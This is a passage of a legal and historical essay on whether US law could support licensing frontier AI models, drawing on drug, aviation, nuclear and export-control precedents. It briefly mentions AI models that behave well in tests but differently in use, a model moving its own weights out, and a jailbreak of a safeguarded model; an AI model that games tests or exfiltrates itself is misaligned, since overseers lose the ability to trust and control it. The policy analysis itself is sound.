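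Drug law tightened more slowly. Under the 1906 Food and Drugs Act, officials punished false labels after the product was on sale. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts that Clark Stanley was fined $20 after federal chemists tested his snake oil liniment in 1916 and found that it was mainly mineral oil. The law did not require toxicity tests for new drugs. In 1937, a Tennessee company sold a sulfa drug dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze, and 105 patients died. According to the FDA, Congress then passed a drug bill that had been stalled for five years. The new law required proof of safety before release, so the agency went from mostly confiscating bad drugs to evaluating new ones (*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*).

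Until 1962, a drug application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. Congress changed this after thalidomide, a sedative that an FDA reviewer had kept off the American market, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Since then, a company has needed the agency's explicit approval and evidence that the drug works. Patients have challenged the system without success. In *Abigail Alliance*, a federal appeals court applied rational basis review and rejected a claim by terminally ill patients.

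In 1955 more than 260 people caught polio from licensed vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories, because two batches contained live virus. The Surgeon General recommended suspending all polio vaccination until officials had inspected every manufacturer's plant, so Cutter's competitors had to stop too.

In meatpacking, Congress put inspectors inside the plants. The large packers persuaded it to have taxpayers pay for the inspections, which at least kept inspectors from depending on fees from the firms they inspected. The *Wolff* decision of 1923 allowed packers to ignore state wage orders, but they still had to admit federal meat inspectors.

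### Cars, aircraft and reactors

The government writes performance standards for cars, and manufacturers certify that their cars meet them. They need no permission to sell a new model, but officials test some cars afterwards. In *Chrysler*, a federal appeals court agreed that the government could require equipment that was not yet ready for the market. But it set aside a crash-protection standard because the government had not described the test dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same result.

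According to figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce, road deaths fell from 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1967 to 3.35 in 1977. The 1966 Act and the national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which Congress imposed in 1974, probably both contributed. But the rate had already fallen by 43 percent between the mid-1940s and 1957, without any federal vehicle standards.

Aircraft makers must have new designs certified by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress created what is now the FAA in 1958, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher cite this as an example of governments acting only after a catastrophe. The agency has too few engineers to check every part, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturers' own employees. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and investigators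 partly blamed this delegation.

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 without a disaster to prompt it, because it wanted private companies to build reactors, which had been a government monopoly. Labor unions challenged the construction permit for the Fermi reactor near Detroit because the Atomic Energy Commission had not yet fully established that it would be safe to run. The Supreme Court allowed the commission to settle that later. Justice William O. Douglas warned in dissent that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but nobody was hurt. A regulator that first reviewed an AI model after the developer had spent billions on training it would face the same pressure to approve it, which is an argument for some review before training starts.

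### Price control ended and safety control stayed

The federal government regulated airline competition and airline safety for different reasons. Under the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, federal officials decided which airlines could fly a route and what they could charge. Supporters of the act feared that unlimited competition would ruin a young industry. Safety certification, which had begun in 1926, was justified by the danger of crashes.

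By the 1970s many economists in both parties thought the Civil Aeronautics Board was protecting established airlines and keeping fares high. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out the board's control of routes and fares, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The FAA kept certifying aircraft, pilots and airlines. Congress loosened economic control of railroads and trucking in 1980 and kept safety rules for them too. Airline safety was improving in the 1980s, according to research that Langlois and colleagues cite, although the public thought it was getting worse.

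Officials can justify controlling prices and entry only while a market has some special feature, such as a natural monopoly, and a market can lose that feature. The case for safety rules depends on a danger, which competition doesn't remove and may increase. Steamboats are an early example, since Congress passed the first federal safety law for them fourteen years after the New York steamboat monopoly ended.

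A nuclear plant can be subject to both safety and economic regulation. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new reactors on economic grounds, because Congress had given the federal government control of radiation hazards but left the states to decide whether a plant was needed and what its owner, usually a monopoly utility, could charge.

A government would weaken its case for testing frontier models by also setting prices or limiting the number of developers. Safety rules are never fully separate from limits on competition, though, because an expensive safety license keeps some firms out whatever its purpose.

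### The drug, aviation and nuclear camps

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, wants companies to satisfy a regulator before release, as drugmakers do (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they were "proven safe," "just like an FDA drug." *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discussed the reported plan in May 2026 as an "FDA for AI." The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then seemed to retreat from it, promising that the president would empower innovators and "not bureaucracy."

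Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, prefers the aviation model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He would have a government agency or licensed private evaluators test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse a release. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. OpenAI published a proposal the same month, but the evaluator in that proposal could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

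Mark and Scher borrow from nuclear licensing the requirement that a plant include features to prevent accidents. For AI, they suggest isolating systems from outside networks and preventing both people and the model itself from moving the model's weights out. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than airplanes, in which case he would want stricter rules than he now proposes.

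Opponents usually attack the drug comparison. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) warns that pre-approval would hold back AI as it has held back promising medicines. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in Reason, objects to any new agency for AI, noting that America had no "Federal Internet Agency" during the digital revolution. But Congress regulated steamboats, vaccines and aircraft while those industries were young, so the internet is only one precedent.

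### Where frontier AI fits badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's veto. The regulator can insist on good tests because the company needs its approval, and it can use the veto sensibly because it has the test results. This works for drugs under conditions that AI only partly meets.

The biggest gap is in testing. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, how to measure it, and how to estimate its probability from trials. Much AI testing is red teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous behavior. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that banks ran before 2008, which omitted a severe enough fall in house prices because nobody had imagined one. Training may also teach a model to behave well in tests but differently in use. Steamboat inspection achieved little until inspectors had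 a meaningful test to run, and the carmakers' successful court challenge over the crash-test dummy shows that a court may reject a standard that lacks one. A government could reasonably start by paying for better tests, as the Treasury did with boilers.

AI accidents are also harder to count. Explosions happened every year on the western rivers, so people could see whether a law was working. The AI disasters that legislators fear most have not happened, and Carpenter and Ezell warn against assuming that the worst past event is the worst possible one. Nuclear power is a closer parallel because its regulators must judge designs mostly by analysis. Reports of smaller AI incidents will help, but they may reveal little about a rare catastrophe.

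A boiler or a pill stays the same after approval, but customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to software that gives it new abilities. It may then be unclear whether the original approval still covers the model. A rejected drug does no harm in storage, but someone could steal a rejected model's weights and run them. Officials also can't recall weights that a developer has published. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should also cover large training runs. It helps regulators that these runs need big data centers, where cloud providers can detect them.

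Speed is another concern. The unsigned essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach registration, while many AI models stay current for only 10 to 15 months. The comparison is a little unfair, because the drug figure includes discovery and software tests don't have to wait for patients to respond. But even a six-month review would take up a large part of a model's useful life.

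The same essay also raises the prior-restraint objection. The older statutes offer little help in answering it, because they covered equipment such as boilers, and no court had to decide whether that equipment was expressive.

Frontier AI does fit the drug model in two respects that the model's critics tend to overlook. First, there are few leading developers, as in other industries with high development costs, so an agency could get to know each one. Second, these developers release new models repeatedly. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies behave well toward the FDA because their future profits depend on its next decisions, and the same incentive should work on a company that wants approval for a new model every few months.

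An agency would still need staff. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 examiners overseeing American banks. Even the FDA struggles to enforce its conditions. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

### Drug delay and nuclear stagnation

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* relies most heavily on the history of beta blockers. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. According to the essay, experts estimate that such delays lead to thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials have the wrong incentives because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug but rarely notices the people who died waiting for a good one. Delaying a general-purpose AI model could slow progress in every field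 at once. Requiring approval would also favor large companies, since they can afford lawyers and delays.

The argument about incentives is strong, and better management alone would not fix those incentives. The estimates of deaths are weaker evidence because they count only one kind of error. A full account would subtract the people the FDA protected from drugs like thalidomide and include the value of public trust, which the Chicago parents of 1901 had lost. A company or hospital that can't judge whether an AI model is safe may adopt it sooner if someone competent has tested it.

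Others accept the criticism but would keep the veto. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) would keep the FDA as gatekeeper but drop trials that have become a ritual. Dean Ball expects an FDA backlog to keep new AI-discovered drugs from Americans for a time, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* (2025). Amodei shares that concern and wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some experiments. He wants faster drug approval and stricter control of AI, which is consistent if AI is becoming more dangerous while new drugs are becoming safer. As head of an AI company, he has a commercial interest in both predictions.

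Critics of nuclear licensing point out that American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978. They blame licensing delays and safety requirements that changed during construction and forced expensive rebuilding. Defenders reply that orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. The first reactors to go through the whole process under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, partly support both sides. The commission licensed them in 2012, but the first did not enter service until 2023, at a cost far above the estimate. Permission to build was not the only obstacle, though the commission's rules also governed construction.

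Nuclear regulators ask whether a plant provides adequate protection, without considering how many people would die from the pollution of a coal plant that a utility might build instead. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would avoid part of that problem by treating risk mitigation as acceptable if it is enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is closer to how the FDA evaluates drugs. It would require someone to estimate both the benefits of a general-purpose model and the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

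## What an agency needs from Congress, and how much evidence of danger

Federal inspectors could test boilers and federal reviewers could reject drugs because Congress had passed statutes authorizing it. No agency has comparable authority over frontier AI models, so a president who wanted to require licenses today would have to look for another legal basis.

### Why a president cannot license models alone

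In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman expected a strike to stop steel production, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no such power. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the order needed a basis in a statute or the Constitution, and he found no basis in either. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it.

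Judges now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which said a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's wishes. Congress has been silent about licensing AI models, so a president's authority to order developers to get permits would be uncertain. He would also have little power of his own to rely on, because the Constitution gives Congress control of commerce, and Truman lost even though he could cite a war as justification.

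Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system without a plausible statutory basis. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration built such a system anyway, through export controls and requests to companies, without explicit authority from Congress.

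### Old statutes and major questions

An agency is more likely to rely on broad words in an old statute than on the president's own powers. The major questions doctrine is meant to stop agencies from relying on such words when the stakes are very high. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" did not let it push the whole country away from coal. The Court had already refused to let a workplace safety agency use its general powers to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people. In 2023 it held that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not allow the cancellation of $430 billion in loans.

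If the Federal Trade Commission tried to license AI models under its power to stop "unfair" business practices, a court would probably say that Congress must make such a large decision itself. Releasing a dangerous model might count as "unfair", but the commission has never used that power to make an industry get permission before selling its products.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to an emergency law in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency, and President Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The government had collected more than $200 billion by the time it lost, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Six justices agreed that the act did not authorize tariffs.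 Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part. The other three justices in the majority reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

A developer challenging a domestic AI rule would still have a strong argument under the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous, which may be true for trade and foreign policy. The three dissenters wanted an exception for foreign affairs, but all three had joined the majority in *West Virginia*. So six justices have supported the doctrine in a domestic case, and the other three might reject a vague claim of power without relying on it.

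The 1977 act lets a president "prevent or prohibit" many transactions, and the U.S. Supreme Court left that power intact. But the threat must come largely from abroad, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreigner has an interest. The act is therefore better suited to blocking a Chinese model than to deciding when an American company may sell to American customers. The government might cite a developer's foreign shareholders or customers to satisfy the property requirement, but a court that had just read the act narrowly would probably be skeptical. Mark and Scher think emergency powers might cover dangerous AI in a true emergency, but they want an approval system that applies long before one.

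### Who decides what the statute means

For forty years, under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, federal officials had made herring crews pay up to $710 a day for observers on their boats. The statute allowed officials to require observers but did not specify whether herring crews had to pay for them. The Court did not settle who should pay, but it told judges to decide for themselves what unclear statutes mean.

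An AI statute that required outside auditors without specifying who pays them would invite the same lawsuit. More seriously, a developer could ask a judge to decide what "frontier model" or "deploy" means, and the judge would not have to defer to the agency's engineers.

Congress can avoid much of this by openly delegating a choice to the agency. Roberts wrote in *Loper Bright* that a statute may tell an agency to define a term or use a flexible word such as "reasonable." A judge then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and gave sensible reasons. A careful drafter would specify whether the agency has the largest powers, such as blocking a release, and let it decide the details of testing.

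### How much Congress may hand over

Even a clear delegation can be too broad, because the Constitution gives Congress all federal legislative power. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever fills in the details. This limit is weak in practice. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle only in 1935, in two cases about the National Industrial Recovery Act.

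Opponents of federal regulation hoped that *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) would strengthen the nondelegation doctrine. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, schools and people on low incomes. The Federal Communications Commission sets the rate, and the challengers objected that Congress had set no maximum. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, upheld the fund. She reasoned that Congress had said which services to support and had told the commission to raise a "sufficient" amount, which she read as both a minimum and a maximum.

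An AI statute that listed the dangers and set the required level of safety should easily pass this test. A law that only directed an agency to "regulate advanced AI" might fail, especially if it allowed heavy penalties, because Kagan wrote that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. The kill-switch bill described by Roll Call would be more open to challenge than most because it lets an agency decide what the bill covers. Courts would probably uphold it if its text explained what makes an incident an emergency.

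### Auditors, industry standards and other private bodies

Many AI proposals rely on private organizations to write standards or inspect developers. *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) shows the legal danger most clearly. Congress had let the producers of two-thirds of the nation's coal and the representatives of most miners agree on maximum working hours that bound every other producer. The Supreme Court called this a delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because it let companies regulate their own competitors. Congress rewrote the law so that private coal boards proposed prices and a federal commission decided whether to approve them. The Court upheld the new version in 1940.

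A similar dispute arose over a 2008 law that told Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, and the Federal Railroad Administration to write punctuality standards together. Freight railroads own most of the track that Amtrak uses, so the standards pressured them to let its trains go first. If Amtrak and the agency disagreed, an arbitrator would decide. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2013 as a delegation to a private company. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose. The appeals court struck the law down again in 2016, this time reasoning that a self-interested company should not have power over its rivals. In 2018 it removed the arbitrator and upheld the rest, since the agency could then refuse any standard it disliked.

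*Consumers' Research* also involved a private body, a nonprofit company whose board is drawn partly from the telephone industry. The company estimates how much money the subsidy fund needs each quarter. The challengers said the commission almost always accepted the company's figures. Kagan found no violation, because the company only advised the commission, which could change the figures and controlled the company's work.

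These cases would make it legally risky for Congress to turn a standard written by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into a binding rule for a smaller developer. The legal risk would be much lower if a federal agency reviewed the standard, invited comments and adopted it. A clause that automatically adopted later versions would bring the risk back, because the companies could then change the law by revising their own document.

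An AI statute could avoid a dispute over private enforcement powers by letting outside auditors inspect and report while officials decide on penalties. Courts have disagreed about a private horse-racing authority that makes safety rules, investigates trainers and imposes fines. The Fifth Circuit objected to its rule-making powers in 2022, so Congress let the Federal Trade Commission change the authority's rules. The Fifth Circuit accepted that change but still objected to the authority's power to enforce the rules, while two other appeals courts upheld the whole arrangement. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent the cases back for reconsideration in light of *Consumers' Research*.

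### Making a rule, and how long it takes

An agency with the power to make a rule usually has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes a proposal with the main evidence for it, and anyone may comment. The agency then publishes a final version that explains its reasons and answers the important objections. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. A company that the rule harms can sue, and a court can set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious" or goes beyond the power Congress gave the agency.

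A court can block a rule because the agency failed to answer a single comment well. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices blocked an air pollution plan for 23 states. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out, and the EPA had not given a good answer.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, studied 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average. The fastest took about a year and the slowest nearly fourteen. Workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, according to a later report by the same office.

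The Center for American Progress reports that Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026, and that OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in late June. An agency that started writing a rule in April and took the average time would finish in 2030. Mark and Scher see this mismatch in speed as one of the largest obstacles to an approval system.

The 180-day deadline for the main rules in the FRONTIER Act looks too short. Under a 1993 executive order, the White House may take up to 90 days to review an important proposal and another 90 to review the final version, and agencies should normally allow 60 days for comments. Those periods add up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rules. Officials could meet the deadline only by shortening every stage, and a rushed rule is easier to challenge in court.

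The bill partly avoids the problem by listing in the statute what a safety plan must contain. Large developers would have to publish a plan within a year of enactment even if the rules were late. The bill's outside assessments are more vulnerable to delay, because the largest developers would not need an assessor until a year after the government had licensed the first one able to take on a client.

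Agencies can also move faster by issuing an order to a single company, because such an order doesn't require public comment. Guidance is also quick, but it isn't binding, so developers may ignore it. A sensible rule for AI would set a lasting goal, such as protecting model weights from a specified kind of attacker, and leave the latest testing methods to guidance.

### Skipping the comment period

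An agency may skip public comment if it has good cause to find that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." The Government Accountability Office found that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal, most often citing good cause. Many agencies instead take comments after issuing the rule.

Courts look for a real emergency before letting an agency issue a rule without waiting for public comments. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government require vaccination for many health workers without that wait, because officials expected COVID-19 and influenza to spread that winter. But in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court rejected a rushed rule that let a truck maker sell engines that broke pollution limits if it paid a penalty. The company's own choice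 of technology had caused its trouble, and the court saw no threat to public safety.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might have justified issuing a temporary rule about isolating AI agents during tests without public comment. It would not justify doing the same for a permanent licensing system, which an agency would need months to design. An agency that often claimed good cause to skip comment because AI moves quickly would probably lose, since the same argument would exempt every AI rule. Congress can relax the rulemaking procedure, as it has for most export-control rules.

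### Acting before the proof is complete

A regulator can easily prove danger after a disaster, but how much evidence it needs to act before one depends mainly on the statute. Two court decisions about chemicals show the range.

In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the agency control fuels whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Lead was a known poison, but people also took it in from food, water and paint, so the agency could not say exactly how much harm came from car exhaust. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that danger means a risk of harm, so officials didn't have to wait for proof of injury. He also thought a small chance of great harm could count as much as a large chance of less harm.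 Congress approved this approach in 1977 and changed the wording to cover pollution that officials could "reasonably" expect to endanger people. Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 as leaded gasoline use declined.

*Ethyl* is a useful precedent for some AI risks. Cyberattacks and dangerous pathogens clearly cause harm, and the dispute is about how much a model adds to the risk, much as the dispute over lead was about how much exhaust added to people's exposure. Researchers can study a model's contribution by comparing people who use it with people who have only a search engine. *Ethyl* is less helpful for a complete loss of control over an AI system, because there is no known hazard comparable to lead and much of the argument is theoretical.

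The Supreme Court was more demanding in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, a 1980 case about benzene, which causes leukemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, on the theory that no level was known to be safe. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, said that the agency first had to show a "significant risk" at the old limit. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be. He added that the agency did not need scientific certainty and could lean toward caution where reputable scientists disagreed.

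The agency reissued the limit of 1 part per million in 1987. It now estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukemia deaths per thousand workers. The evidence supported the rule, but collecting it and completing a new rule had taken seven years.

Stevens's numbers work badly for rare disasters. Suppose releasing a model has a 1 percent chance of causing an attack that kills 50 Americans, close to the smallest catastrophe in the FRONTIER Act. The extra risk to each of 340 million Americans is then about one in 680 million, which is near the level he dismissed. A disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening would have to kill 34 million people to put each American at a one-in-a-thousand risk, and few people would say a government must ignore anything smaller. Congress isn't bound by Stevens's figures, since he was interpreting one statute about workers,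 and it should tell an AI agency to consider the total harm from an incident as well as the risk to each person. Even so, the expected toll in the first example is only half a death, so the case for a heavy condition would have to rest on larger disasters or on a special public interest in preventing mass deaths.

### Reasons, predictions and the burden of proof

Whatever the statute says, an agency has to explain how it got from its evidence to its decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the Reagan administration's cancellation of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Officials said the rule's benefits had become too uncertain because most carmakers planned to install belts that drivers could easily detach. The Court rejected the decision because uncertainty alone did not explain it and the officials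 had not considered simply requiring airbags.

Under the same reasoning, an AI agency could not block a model just by saying that nobody understands the risk, and a later administration could not repeal a testing rule for that reason alone. But the agency would not need evidence of past deaths. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), which concerned an agency's prediction about whether buried nuclear waste would leak, the Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An AI regulator could build a record from test results, near misses, expert estimates and thefts of model weights, as long as it explained why this evidence suggested a larger danger.

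Nuclear law also shows that a regulator can set safety requirements with little accident history. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public, which does not mean zero risk. The appeals court that decided *Ethyl* held in 1987 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate, though it may when it asks for more. One of the commission's benchmarks is no more than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Nobody can check that by waiting for accidents, so engineers estimate how often each pump or valve will fail and calculate which combinations of failures would damage the core. AI researchers can't yet do this well, because they don't have a comparable list of parts and failure rates.

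The nuclear statute also puts the burden of proof on the company that wants a license, whereas under the workplace safety law, the agency had to prove that benzene was dangerous. For AI, who bears this burden matters more than the exact probability that Congress chooses, because when evidence is missing, a model can be released if the agency must prove danger but not if the developer must prove safety. A developer would find it very hard to prove that a general-purpose model could never contribute to a disaster, so an approval statute should also say what evidence is enough.

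### Two bills checked against these rules

Congress has enacted neither of the two bills that come closest to meeting these requirements. Representative Obernolte and five colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with three Republicans and three Democrats among the six sponsors. It was still in committee in early September (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill went to the Commerce Committee in September 2025. A year later, the two senators were pressing leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first.

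| What a statute needs | FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Express power over models | Commerce secretary may suspend or restrict a model | Energy secretary must test it, and nobody may deploy it without taking part |
| A standard to guide officials | Imminent catastrophic risk for an order; benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk for an assessment | A compute threshold that only Congress can approve changing |
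| Public control of private bodies | Commerce licenses assessors and can revoke their licenses | The department runs the tests |
| Evidence before officials act | Written finding with its factual basis for a final order | None, because testing comes first and has no pass mark |
| Court review | One federal court reviews final orders | No special provision, so ordinary review would apply |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is easier to defend on these grounds because it requires less of developers. Its tests would also produce evidence that Congress or an agency could use to justify a stricter law later.

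The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is much stronger, and its drafters plainly expected lawsuits. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days based on a preliminary judgment. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. If the developer asked on the tenth day and the secretary took the full 30 days allowed to decide, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one expired.

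The bill would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who used another law for that purpose would be acting against the will of Congress, the situation in which Jackson thought presidential power was weakest.

The bill's use of private assessors should be lawful because they must be independent of the AI industry, unlike the coal producers of 1936, and they report to officials instead of imposing fines. A developer must describe how it will respond to the assessors' advice, but the bill sets no penalty for failing to fix the problem. The bill requires the Commerce Department to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action," but does not specify whether those rules may bind developers. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide that, and might find the phrase too vague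 to let the department order changes.

A smaller problem is that the under secretary for AI security would write most of the rules, but the Commerce secretary would appoint that official without a Senate vote. The Constitution allows this for a subordinate officer, and in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) the Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement because a cabinet secretary could remove the officials and review their decisions. Congress could prevent a challenge by stating that the Commerce secretary may review the under secretary's rules. It could also add a severability clause, which would require courts to keep the rest of the statute if they struck down one part.

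The definition of an emergency needs the most work. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now but allows the disaster to be years away, so the government could suspend almost any model that poses a serious long-term danger. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean the harm itself is close, and a judge worried about such a large power might agree. If Congress wants officials to act early, it should say so and state how likely and severe the harm must be.

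## Export controls and the Defense Production Act

Neither bill is law, so the Trump administration used an export control statute to restrict two frontier models in June 2026. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Two other statutes give presidents powers over defense production and economic emergencies. President Biden used the first, the Defense Production Act, in 2023 to require developers to report on large training runs. Congress wrote all three laws to protect national security, and none contains a safety standard for AI.

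### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) describes the Act as the legal basis for its main powers, which it exercises through the Export Administration Regulations.

A company must first determine whether it has an "item," meaning a commodity, software or technology. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the export rules cover nearly every item in the United States, American-made items anywhere, and some foreign goods that contain American parts or derive from American technology. Most items can go to most countries without a license. Whether a company needs one depends on the item, destination,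 recipient and intended use.

In export controls, "technology" means information necessary for the development, production or use of another item, such as the instructions for making a jet engine.

Sharing controlled technology within the United States can also count as an export. Under the deemed-export rule, giving it to a French engineer working in Ohio counts as an export to France. The rule is based on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence and does not apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

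The bureau can also send a company an "is informed" letter, requiring it to get a license for something the published rules allow without one. The letter takes effect immediately, without a proposal or public comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

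Companies have little chance of overturning these decisions in court. The 2018 Act exempts the decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its sections on judicial review, so a company can't ask a judge to set an order aside as arbitrary. It can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials went far outside the statute, but the second argument rarely works. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend restrictions on a Chinese textile company because the company had not shown an extreme and obvious error. In 2025, the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass". A developer could instead ignore the letter and dispute its legality when prosecuted, but few executives would risk prison to get a ruling.

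### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak), and the government learned of their report.

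Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which Anthropic received on June 12, required a license to export either model anywhere or to give any foreign national access, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties," according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

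The order left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable them for every customer, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Business customers made the problem harder because, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes, an American company's software may call a model automatically on behalf of foreign employees.

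Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials were trying to block Fable 5 for Americans too and knew that Anthropic could comply only by switching it off. It cites an Axios report in which an official said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. That sounds more like concern about attacks on American networks than about foreign intelligence services acquiring a product, though the two concerns overlap.

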